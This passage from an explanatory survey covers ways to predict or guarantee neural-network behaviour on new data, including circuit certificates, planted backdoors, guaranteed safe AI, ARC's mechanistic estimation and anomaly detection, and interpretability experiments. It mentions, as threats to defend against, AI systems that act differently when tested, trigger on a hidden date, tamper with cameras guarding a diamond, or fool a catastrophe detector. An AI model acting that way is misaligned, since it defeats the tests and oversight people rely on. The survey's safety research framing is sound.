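err_Q(network) ≤ err_Q(circuit) + Pr[input outside the region], for inputs from Q

For regions as small as those in the experiments, the last term is close to 1 under almost any realistic target distribution. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a change 100 times larger than the certificate allows. Even if the region contained every input, one would still need the correct labels to bound the circuit's own error, since the circuit in the two-bit example would use the wrong bit if the network did.

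The certificate of Anani and colleagues covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit, not to the inputs on which people use the network. The vision certificate allows for replacing one of the 50 photographs, whereas a new distribution could replace all of them. Stability also doesn't imply that a circuit uses the right cue. If two bits agree in every example, they also agree in every random subset. An algorithm that picks the component reading the second bit will then pick it every time, and that component will get the strongest possible certificate. The method can detect a cue only if it is missing from some of the examples.

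### The cost of finding small circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find small circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether some circuit with at most k components gives the same output as the network on one particular input. This is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every network.

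Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means proving that no input distinguishes it from the network. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems have the form "does something exist that works in every case?" Many of the problems remain hard even if an approximately minimal circuit is enough. Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are an exception, because the binary search finds them quickly.

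These results concern the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be easier. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, for example, some circuits were as small as possible. The results also assume that P ≠ NP (or, for the harder version, a similar conjecture), which nobody has proved. Even if these conjectures are true, algorithms that take more than polynomial time could still be fast enough for circuits of moderate size.

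A guarantee does not require the smallest circuit, since a proof about a larger one is just as valid. The compact proofs for the largest-of-four task, for example, did not use a minimal circuit. But if researchers can find only very large circuits, there is little reason to expect short proofs.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A network may have more than one minimal circuit. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, which are A alone and the four pairs that combine B or C with D or E. The explanation for A is "copy x₂", while for the pair B and D it is "take x₁, then combine it with x₁ XOR x₂". Both circuits reproduce the network perfectly, and neither has a part that can be removed.

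In 2025, Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations. They found it at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms perfectly predicted how the output changes when researchers replace some activations with those from another input, and even a single algorithm matched several parts of the activation space equally well.

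If two explanations reproduce the network on every possible input, they predict the same behaviour under every target distribution, so either is good enough for a guarantee. An explanation tested only on source inputs may fail on target inputs. For example, suppose that the network outputs x₂ and that x₁ is always 0 in the source data. Component D, which outputs x₁ XOR x₂, then matches the network on every test, but it gives the opposite output whenever x₁ is 1 in the target data.

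One response is to compare networks without stating their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of a network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then compare internal representations to produce a score from 0 to 1. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other network about as closely as it resembles its original.

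Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates, and made 100 networks from each program. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, language models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

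If the method is reliable, a researcher could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger model that uses the same algorithm. But the language experiment used 200 sentences of one kind, and two models that work alike on those sentences may work differently on others.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a network's training can plant behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off and that nobody can find efficiently by inspecting the finished weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites such backdoors as an extreme case of what testing can miss.

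Cryptographers have proved versions of this for simple networks under two assumptions. One is that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This follows from lattice assumptions like those behind the hardness of agnostically learning halfspaces. Attacks on specially structured lattices do not refute these lattice assumptions. The other assumption is that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning roughly that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern in a few coordinates of very noisy data. Nobody has published a proof or a refutation of either assumption.

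These results rule out any method that finds every hidden behaviour in every network from the weights alone. They do not show that ordinary training hides behaviours in this way. Someone who had observed the training might also find behaviours that someone inspecting only the final weights could not.

### Proofs for deployed systems

Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for whole AI systems in use. They call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three components:

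- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with a range of values to cover differences between patients. The specification might require blood sugar to stay between two limits with a probability of at least 99.999%. The verifier would have to show that the system meets this requirement for every patient within the range.

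The world model serves the same purpose as a family of target distributions in learning theory. The guarantee requires future inputs to fall within what the world model allows, but they need not resemble past inputs.

The main argument for the proposal is that testing cannot guarantee how a system will behave in use. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once used to them. A system could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

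Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might strengthen tests. If two independent components each fail at most once in a thousand cases, and the system fails only if both do, it fails at most once in a million. Engineers already reason this way about separate sensors, and interpretability might let them do the same for parts of a single network. However, a distribution shift can destroy the independence, as when fog affects both a car's camera and its laser scanner.

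Critics focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the state of the world.

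The specification is also difficult to write. A rule such as "never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing attempts at both, but accept that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or having a system learn a probability distribution over specifications. A learned specification may be wrong in situations unlike those it was learned from, which is again a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation.

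A co-author of the proposal answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which names Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques. Supporters of the proposal have made several replies:

- The world model need not be exact. It can be deliberately cautious and allow for more than could really happen.
- The verifier need not produce a formal proof. A sound bound on the probability of harm also counts, as does an estimate that becomes accurate with enough computation.
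- Ordinary engineering works well partly because few people attack it skilfully. Powerful AI systems may search for every weakness, and only a proof can cover every attack open to a given class of attackers.
- AI systems will become much better at mathematics, which will make formal methods cheaper.

If the insulin pump's world model is so cautious that it allows for patients who respond ten times as strongly as any real one, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful dose. Still, Hatfield-Dodds's objection has less force where the world model is easier to check than the AI system. Doctors can test a model of blood sugar on patients without using the pump's software, and can reuse the model for the software's next version. A chatbot's relevant effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a model of that behaviour that could support a proof.

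The prediction about mathematics has come true, but verification is still limited to fairly small networks. Better provers may improve the verifier, but a proof cannot establish that the world model describes the real world or that the specification captures what people want.

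## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without sampling

A proof about a large network has to allow for the case where many small errors all add up, although in practice most of them cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, therefore looks for estimates instead of proofs. It starts from a network's weights and argues from the assumption that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Such an argument may be wrong, but anyone who finds a reason it overlooked can correct it. ARC used to call these heuristic arguments, and now usually calls the results mechanistic estimates.

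### Arguments that can be corrected

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. Someone who understands the model well enough to see that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get an alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas measuring the alarm rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

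Three million samples, one million per condition, give only a rough estimate, because each million contains on average one case of its condition, and often none. With 100 million samples per condition, still only 300 million in total, each probability is accurate to about 10% and their product to about 17%.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one unusual kind of input, which makes up one in two million inputs, triggers all three. Each condition could still hold on one input in a million, but the probability of an alarm would be at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 billion times the estimate. A heuristic argument can contain this error, unlike a valid proof, but pointing out the common cause is enough to correct it.

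The same thing happens in a tiny logical circuit, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), with random bits as inputs. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. A correct estimate has to account for x₂ appearing in both brackets.

ARC conjectures that a correction of this kind always exists. If a computation behaves in a way that simple arguments make extremely unlikely, there should be a reasonably short explanation for it. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) attributes the name of this idea, the "no coincidence principle", to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising computation they have found, and that neural networks differ only in being more complex.

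ARC wants explanations for an algorithm to use in calculating the estimate, not for people to read. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a function takes n bits as input, and a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The function is then tested on a hundred inputs and returns 1 on all of them. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001. Even if the function always returns 1, the estimator can reach that answer only with an explanation of why.

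The sampling estimate is very probably close to the truth for random inputs, but ARC is concerned with AI systems that behave well on every test and badly in some rare situation. A hundred good results do not rule that out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of ARC's researchers, extends the rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general.

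The post's main example is estimating the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The function is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Averaging λ(i) over a sample of 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values for different numbers are unrelated, so the first guess is 0. Checking a number changes the estimated total by 1 or −1, and the estimated average by only one part in 2³⁰, because its value is no evidence about the others. After 1,000 checks the estimate is still within a millionth of 0. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 2¹⁵/2³⁰, or 0.00003, away from 0. The estimate's error is therefore about 0.00003, roughly a thousandth of the error from sampling 1,000 numbers.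 The numbers to check may be chosen at random, as long as nobody treats them as representative.

According to the post, mathematicians have proved the first assumption, while the second is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved that hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis implies only that the sum of the values is about as small as it would be for coin flips. That is enough for this estimate, but it does not establish that individual values are uncorrelated.

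### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which is for mechanistic estimates to be at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about every network architecture. It holds that there is an estimator for the architecture, and that for every setting of the weights there is an explanation that lets the estimator meet the following conditions at any tolerance ε:

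- Time: the estimator takes at most a constant times as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Error: its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling 1/ε² inputs would give on average.
- Advice: the explanation is at most a constant times as long as the list of weights.
- Method: the estimator is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed as much time as about 10,000 runs of the network take, and a typical error of up to 1% of the output's standard deviation.

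The conditions stated so far are too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error condition applies on average over c. A 50-bit context has about 10¹⁵ possible values, so an explanation no larger than the weights of today's networks could not list an answer for each.

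Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation is that the other 90 bits do not matter. If the estimator has time to run all 1,024 cases, it gets the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it assumes that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, and its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. This modest gain is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, but it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure, including most trained networks.

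The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. A second version, called "train and explain", adds a procedure that produces the explanation while the network trains. The procedure can use the same random choices as training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and takes at most a constant times as long. The error condition now applies on average over training runs as well as contexts. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Watching the training may also reveal planted behaviour that cryptography could hide in the finished weights.

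The estimator does not check that its explanation is true. In a compact proof, a false interpretation can only weaken the bound, but here it can make the estimate wrong. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary, because a solution to "train and explain" would already guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. It expects that a version with checkable advice would have to multiply the time allowed by the number of weights.

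### Cumulant propagation

ARC has come closest to its goal with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a particular multi-layer perceptron with random weights and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

The method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are statistics arranged by order. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances, together with the covariances between pairs of neurons. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian, and for an exactly Gaussian distribution they are all zero. ARC introduced the method, cumulant propagation, in 2022. It has four steps:

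1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no correlations. All their higher cumulants are zero.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that the next layer forms. These follow exactly from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the activation function, such as ReLU. For this step, the method approximates the function by a polynomial that fits it well on Gaussian inputs, and ignores cumulants above some order K.
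4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then apply the final weights and return the average.

For example, a first layer might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from two independent standard Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂. The sum and the difference are independent, and each has variance 2. Each output therefore has a mean of exactly 1/√π (about 0.564) and a variance of exactly 1 − 1/π (about 0.682).

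The second layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has average 0 and variance 1.363. If it were Gaussian, the final average would be √(1.363/2π) = 0.466. The true value is 0.399. The Gaussian estimate is wrong because the difference is not Gaussian; for instance, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. Adding the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.442.

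Wide networks are easier to estimate because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, and a sum of many weakly related terms is nearly Gaussian. In a random network of width n, the mean squared error of the estimate is proportional to 1/nᴷ when n is large.

This requires two refinements of the 2022 method. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so ignoring high powers of it does little harm. A neuron's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the same shortcut would leave an error that remains at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately and more accurately. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these refinements, widening the network did not reduce the error.

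### The theorems and the experiments

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks of fixed depth as the width n grows. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the activation functions are polynomials. The error is an average over random weights.

| Method | Condition on ε | Time to reach a mean squared error of order ε² |
|---|---|---|
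| Sampling | None | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n | n²/ε² |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | Also, ε² is at most of order 1/n² | n/ε² |

Ignoring constant factors, the basic algorithm takes as long as sampling, and the factorised one is faster by a factor of n. The factorised algorithm gives the same estimates but stores the cumulants more compactly. For width 256 and K = 3, a full table of third-order cumulants would have about 17 million entries.

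The theorems resemble a PAC guarantee in which the probability is over random networks instead of training samples. For example, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. The theorems do not specify how wide a network has to be before the algorithm beats sampling. They also do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to it.

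Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With width 256 and four hidden layers, their best algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, over a range of seven orders of magnitude. Their mean squared error was sometimes more than 100 times lower. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000 times. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

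These comparisons count operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code for hardware.

Depth is a more basic obstacle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. For width 256 and K = 3, this factor is about 1/262,000 with four layers and 1/17 with a hundred. Nobody knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling on random networks as depth increases without limit. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimators, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

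### Rare events

ARC is most interested in failures too rare to appear in any sample. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that each final neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3.

The algorithm had roughly the computing budget of 5,695 samples. If an event has a probability of about two in a million, that many samples would contain no example of it 99% of the time. If one appeared, sampling would overestimate the probability about a hundredfold. The algorithm's typical error at this probability was under 30%. It beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

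This matters for generalisation because a change of distribution can make rare events common. If Q's density is never more than 1,000 times P's, a failure with probability 10⁻⁹ under P has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ under Q. Ordinary testing on a few thousand inputs can't show that a failure is rare enough for this bound to be useful. A mechanistic estimate might, although it wouldn't be a guarantee. If someone can write down Q, the method can also estimate the failure's probability under Q directly.

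An earlier study tried to estimate rare outputs in small language models. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described this work, which used transformers with one to four layers. Hilton's example of a rare failure is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In the study, Gabriel Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token on inputs from a known distribution. They compared two approaches:

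- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, then uses it to calculate how often more extreme activations would produce the token.
- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much the search favoured them.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Activation extrapolation, the less accurate of the two, is more similar to cumulant propagation, so cumulant propagation's large gains on random networks may not carry over to language models. However, importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the search misses the inputs that cause the failure.

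### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly Gaussian. Training can create specific relations among many neurons, which appear only in high-order cumulants. The number of cumulants grows steeply with their order, so the algorithm cannot track them all. ARC hopes to identify the ones that matter by using an explanation built up during training. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after each change to the weights.

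ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how far away this is. It is a collection of trained networks, each with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family consists of recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a small internal state.

The smallest network ARC discusses has ten weights and only has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where the values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the input falls in. If a₀ and a₁ were always equal, the network would never be wrong. Near the line x₀ = x₁, they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a sliver beside that line. The sliver contains about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000. This estimate agrees with the measured error rate, and reaching the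 same precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of tests.

For a network with 32 weights, ARC roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one stores the largest number seen before the latest (or 0 if all were negative). The researchers then used the same idea to build a larger network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the 432-weight network have denser connections, and the researchers had no account of how the errors in their approximations combine. They could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of that network's accuracy, and ARC would regard matching sampling on it as "a major research breakthrough".

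A commenter on Christiano's post reported calculating this accuracy exactly, but the code is private. The figure also agrees with a sampling estimate to six decimal places. An independent calculation would normally agree that closely only if the estimate used more than 100 billion samples.

One proposal is to treat a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The explanation would describe that distribution, and the estimator would handle the remaining randomness much as it does in an untrained network. In its 2025 post, ARC reported progress on the narrow case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The explanation could supply the high-order quantities the estimate needs, but ARC had not found an efficient way to add up their effects. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand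 a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

### Describing the target distribution

All the results so far use input distributions that can be written down explicitly. A deployed language model receives questions from people, and no calculation on its weights can show how many will ask for homework help or relationship advice. ARC accepts that this information has to come from data. It is more suspicious of the model than of the world because training has optimised the model to look good to people, whereas the world has not been optimised that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

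ARC plans to learn a description of the inputs from samples, then analyse the model mechanistically on that description. For example, suppose each input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails when the input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%, and a hundred test inputs will probably include no failures. But a hundred inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and from that estimate one can calculate a failure rate between about 0.10% and 0.19%.

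The improvement comes from assuming a Gaussian distribution. If large inputs are ten times as common as they would be under that distribution, so are failures, and a hundred samples would be unlikely to show it. A generative model, which turns random noise into images or text, might serve as the description of realistic inputs. The estimator could then treat the generator and the network as one larger network with random inputs. That network would be harder to explain, and the estimate would leave out any kind of input that the generator never produces.

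The same limitation applies to a change of distribution. If Q contains inputs unlike any in the data, someone has to describe them before the estimator can use them. The estimator also needs a precise definition of failure. ARC proposes an automated "catastrophe detector" that examines the model's outputs, but recognises that a more capable model might fool it.

### Detecting good results with the wrong cause

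Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposal for detecting outputs that look good for an unusual reason. It starts by explaining why the model's outputs normally pass the catastrophe detector on the training data. During use, the system would flag any input where the output passes but the explanation does not apply. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. When the cameras show the diamond, it is usually there, but the system might instead have tampered with the cameras.

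If this worked, we wouldn't need to describe Q in advance. In the two-bit example, suppose the network outputs the second bit when the correct label is the first. The explanation of its zero training error relies on the two bits being equal. They differ on the input 10, so a detector could flag that input even if nobody had anticipated it. A PQ learner would also refuse 10, but it would do so even if the network read the correct bit.

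However, nobody has given a precise mathematical definition of what it means for an output to be good for the usual reason. According to ARC's post, its author cannot explain how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set the method aside while it tries to explain low training error.

### The dispute over what needs an explanation

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 argues that the plan will probably fail on empirical regularities, which are facts a network has learned from data but that nothing inside it explains. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But an explanation that may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for safety. The researcher sees no clear way to separate these cases.

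A related objection is that a procedure that rewards deeper explanations might explain more than is needed. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned that gravity causes both. The procedure might work on rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for safety. Also, if a model succeeds partly because it runs code or searches the internet, an explanation of its success has to include facts about those systems.

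ARC clarified in 2026 that it now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the data or the outside world. For example, ARC would have to derive how losing a queen affects a chess program's chance of winning, because this follows from the rules and the two programs. Christiano expects a successful explanation to predict how often one chess program beats another, using less computation than playing the games would.

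ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that are enough to derive the model's performance. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts should not adopt it as a fact about the data. ARC no longer expects to choose which parts of a model's computation deserve an explanation. One explanation, about as long as the list of weights, would cover all the learned structure, and the estimator would handle details without structure as it runs. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn, and it would include those needed to predict the model's training loss.

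These replies make the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling something an empirical regularity. They also make the plan more ambitious, because the explanation has to cover all of a trained network's structure. ARC cannot yet do this for a network with 432 weights.

The critic puts the chance that the full plan succeeds at about zero, while Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI systems can do the research better than people. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network. If ARC succeeds, he expects that its explanations could be used to predict when a change of distribution will make a model less accurate, for instance because the model gives true answers only when its input appears to come from training. If ARC is going to fail,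 he sees a significant chance that this will be clear within six to twelve months.

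## Experiments that predict unseen behaviour from a network's internals

When researchers cannot prove or calculate how a network will behave on new data, they can examine its internals on source data only, try to predict its behaviour, and then test the prediction. The clearest experiments use small networks whose training data fit two different rules.

### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

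In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. As in Wang and Murfet's bracket task, the training data fit both a nesting rule and a counting rule, because they exclude strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 such strings, for example "())(()", which only the counting rule accepts.

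All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on source strings, but on the new strings they formed clusters:

- Counting networks accept nearly every new string, and 66 networks accepted all 1,000.
- Nesting networks reject most of them. Of the 270 networks, 28 rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected all.
- First-symbol networks accept a string if it starts with an opening bracket. There were 18 of these, and they rejected about 55% of the new strings.

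The first-symbol rule would be right on only 75% of source strings, because it accepts half of those it should reject. These 18 networks must therefore use a better rule on source data and the first-symbol rule only on new data, so no accuracy test on source data would have revealed it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the network later learned to suppress it on source strings but not elsewhere. Most other one-layer networks seem to pass through a similar stage. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero and so tends to remove parts a network does not need.

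Depth had a large effect on which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards counting, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. Predicting this from simplicity bias would have required a way to tell which rule is simpler at each depth. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the data could also raise or lower, by more than 90 percentage points, the share of new strings a network rejected.

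### Attention that tracks nesting

Each attention component in these networks has two or four heads, and each head distributes its attention separately. The network outputs its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that marker to each bracket.

A bracket is a violation if, up to that point, more brackets have closed than opened. In "())(()", the number opened minus the number closed runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so the third bracket is a violation. An attention head tracks violations in a string if, for some threshold, every violation gets at least that much attention and every other bracket gets less, or the reverse. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Counting does not require this distinction, so they expected networks with such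 a head to have learned nesting.

The forecast was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that was hierarchical on source data rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a network will accept at least half. This fits an earlier proof that a transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention evenly.

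Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on networks they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on source data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
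| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained with familiar settings, the settings predict behaviour on new strings better than the internals do, but only the internals are useful when the combination of settings is unfamiliar. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted slightly better than the interpretable head. However, they require a classifier trained on networks whose behaviour on new strings is already known, whereas someone who understands the task could propose the head.

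### When a predictive head works against the rule

Most hierarchical heads are of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to non-violating brackets. The new strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last bracket is never a violation.

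Both types are more common in networks that learned nesting. To test whether they help apply the rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave the same result. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a network has learned nesting, even though they interfere with applying the rule.

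This reversal appears when heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that match signs on source strings favour violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on source strings, ablating either type tended to make networks reject fewer new strings. So the heads that support the forecast conflict less with the rule than the headline result suggests.

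The ablations also showed that testing a circuit only on source data can miss its effect on new data. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on source strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on source strings but become unreliable on new ones.

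### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into questions. In the source data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gives the right question. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

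The predictor this time is a head in the first three layers that, on at least 80% of source sentences, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% preferred the main auxiliary on the new sentences, and 85% of all networks that preferred it had such a head. These percentages imply that 45 of the 59 preferred the main auxiliary, compared with 8 of the 20 networks without the head. Always guessing "main auxiliary" would be right for 53 of the 79 networks, and using the head to predict raises this only to 57.

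One reason to expect a modest result is that the main auxiliary is also the first in every source sentence, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The pattern is as ambiguous as the training data, so its interpretation rests on the correlation across networks. Ablating these heads did not change accuracy on source sentences and had no measurable effect on the choice of auxiliary in new ones.

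### Predicting errors one input at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers a single language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would get wrong after the prompts changed.

One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Researchers had already found that the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then copies the name in that position. Huang and colleagues check whether this mechanism still works on a new prompt:

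1. On familiar prompts that the model gets right, find the directions in its activations that carry the position. Overwriting them should change the answer as the mechanism predicts.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations along those directions.
3. Insert them into runs on several of the familiar prompts.
4. If each run then outputs the name in the expected position, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

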